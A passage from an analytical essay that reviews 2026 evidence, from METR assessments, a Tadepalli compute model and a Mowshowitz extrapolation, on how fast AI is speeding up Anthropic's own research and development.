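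Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the scores of Anthropic's models on the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other ways of analyzing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from other developers, the estimate fell to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than others.

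Outsiders can't check much of this. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could speed up other developers. METR was free to publish its overall conclusions, and it disclosed the redactions. In a separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that the models Anthropic had by July 15 had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold, though it agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from them was low.

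METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it. But training compute differs from the compute a company uses for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more compute, and that accounting for this added compute reduces AI's share to less than half.

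Tadepalli uses a model in which

$$\text{software progress} \propto \text{labor}^{0.55} \times \text{compute}^{0.45}.$$

With compute unchanged, AI would have to multiply labor by 3.5 to double the rate of progress. The fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported would multiply the rate by $4^{0.55} \approx 2.1$, enough to account for the whole speed-up. But if the company also doubled its experiment compute, doubling labor would be enough. Anthropic has not published how much its experiment compute grew, so the measured acceleration could reflect either a large effect from AI or a modest one. A company could separate the effects of labor and compute by randomly varying how much of each its research teams get, as Cunningham and colleagues suggest, though the experiment would be expensive.

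The timing fits the search argument better than the insight argument. Anthropic's progress sped up while agents were still poor at open-ended research, so AI did not need excellent taste to help. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration from increasing over the next year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that a naive extrapolation puts fully self-improving AI less than a year away. That extrapolation assumes that agents won't exhaust the easy improvements, as they did in the speed contest, and that gains on well-defined tasks will carry over to the rest of research.
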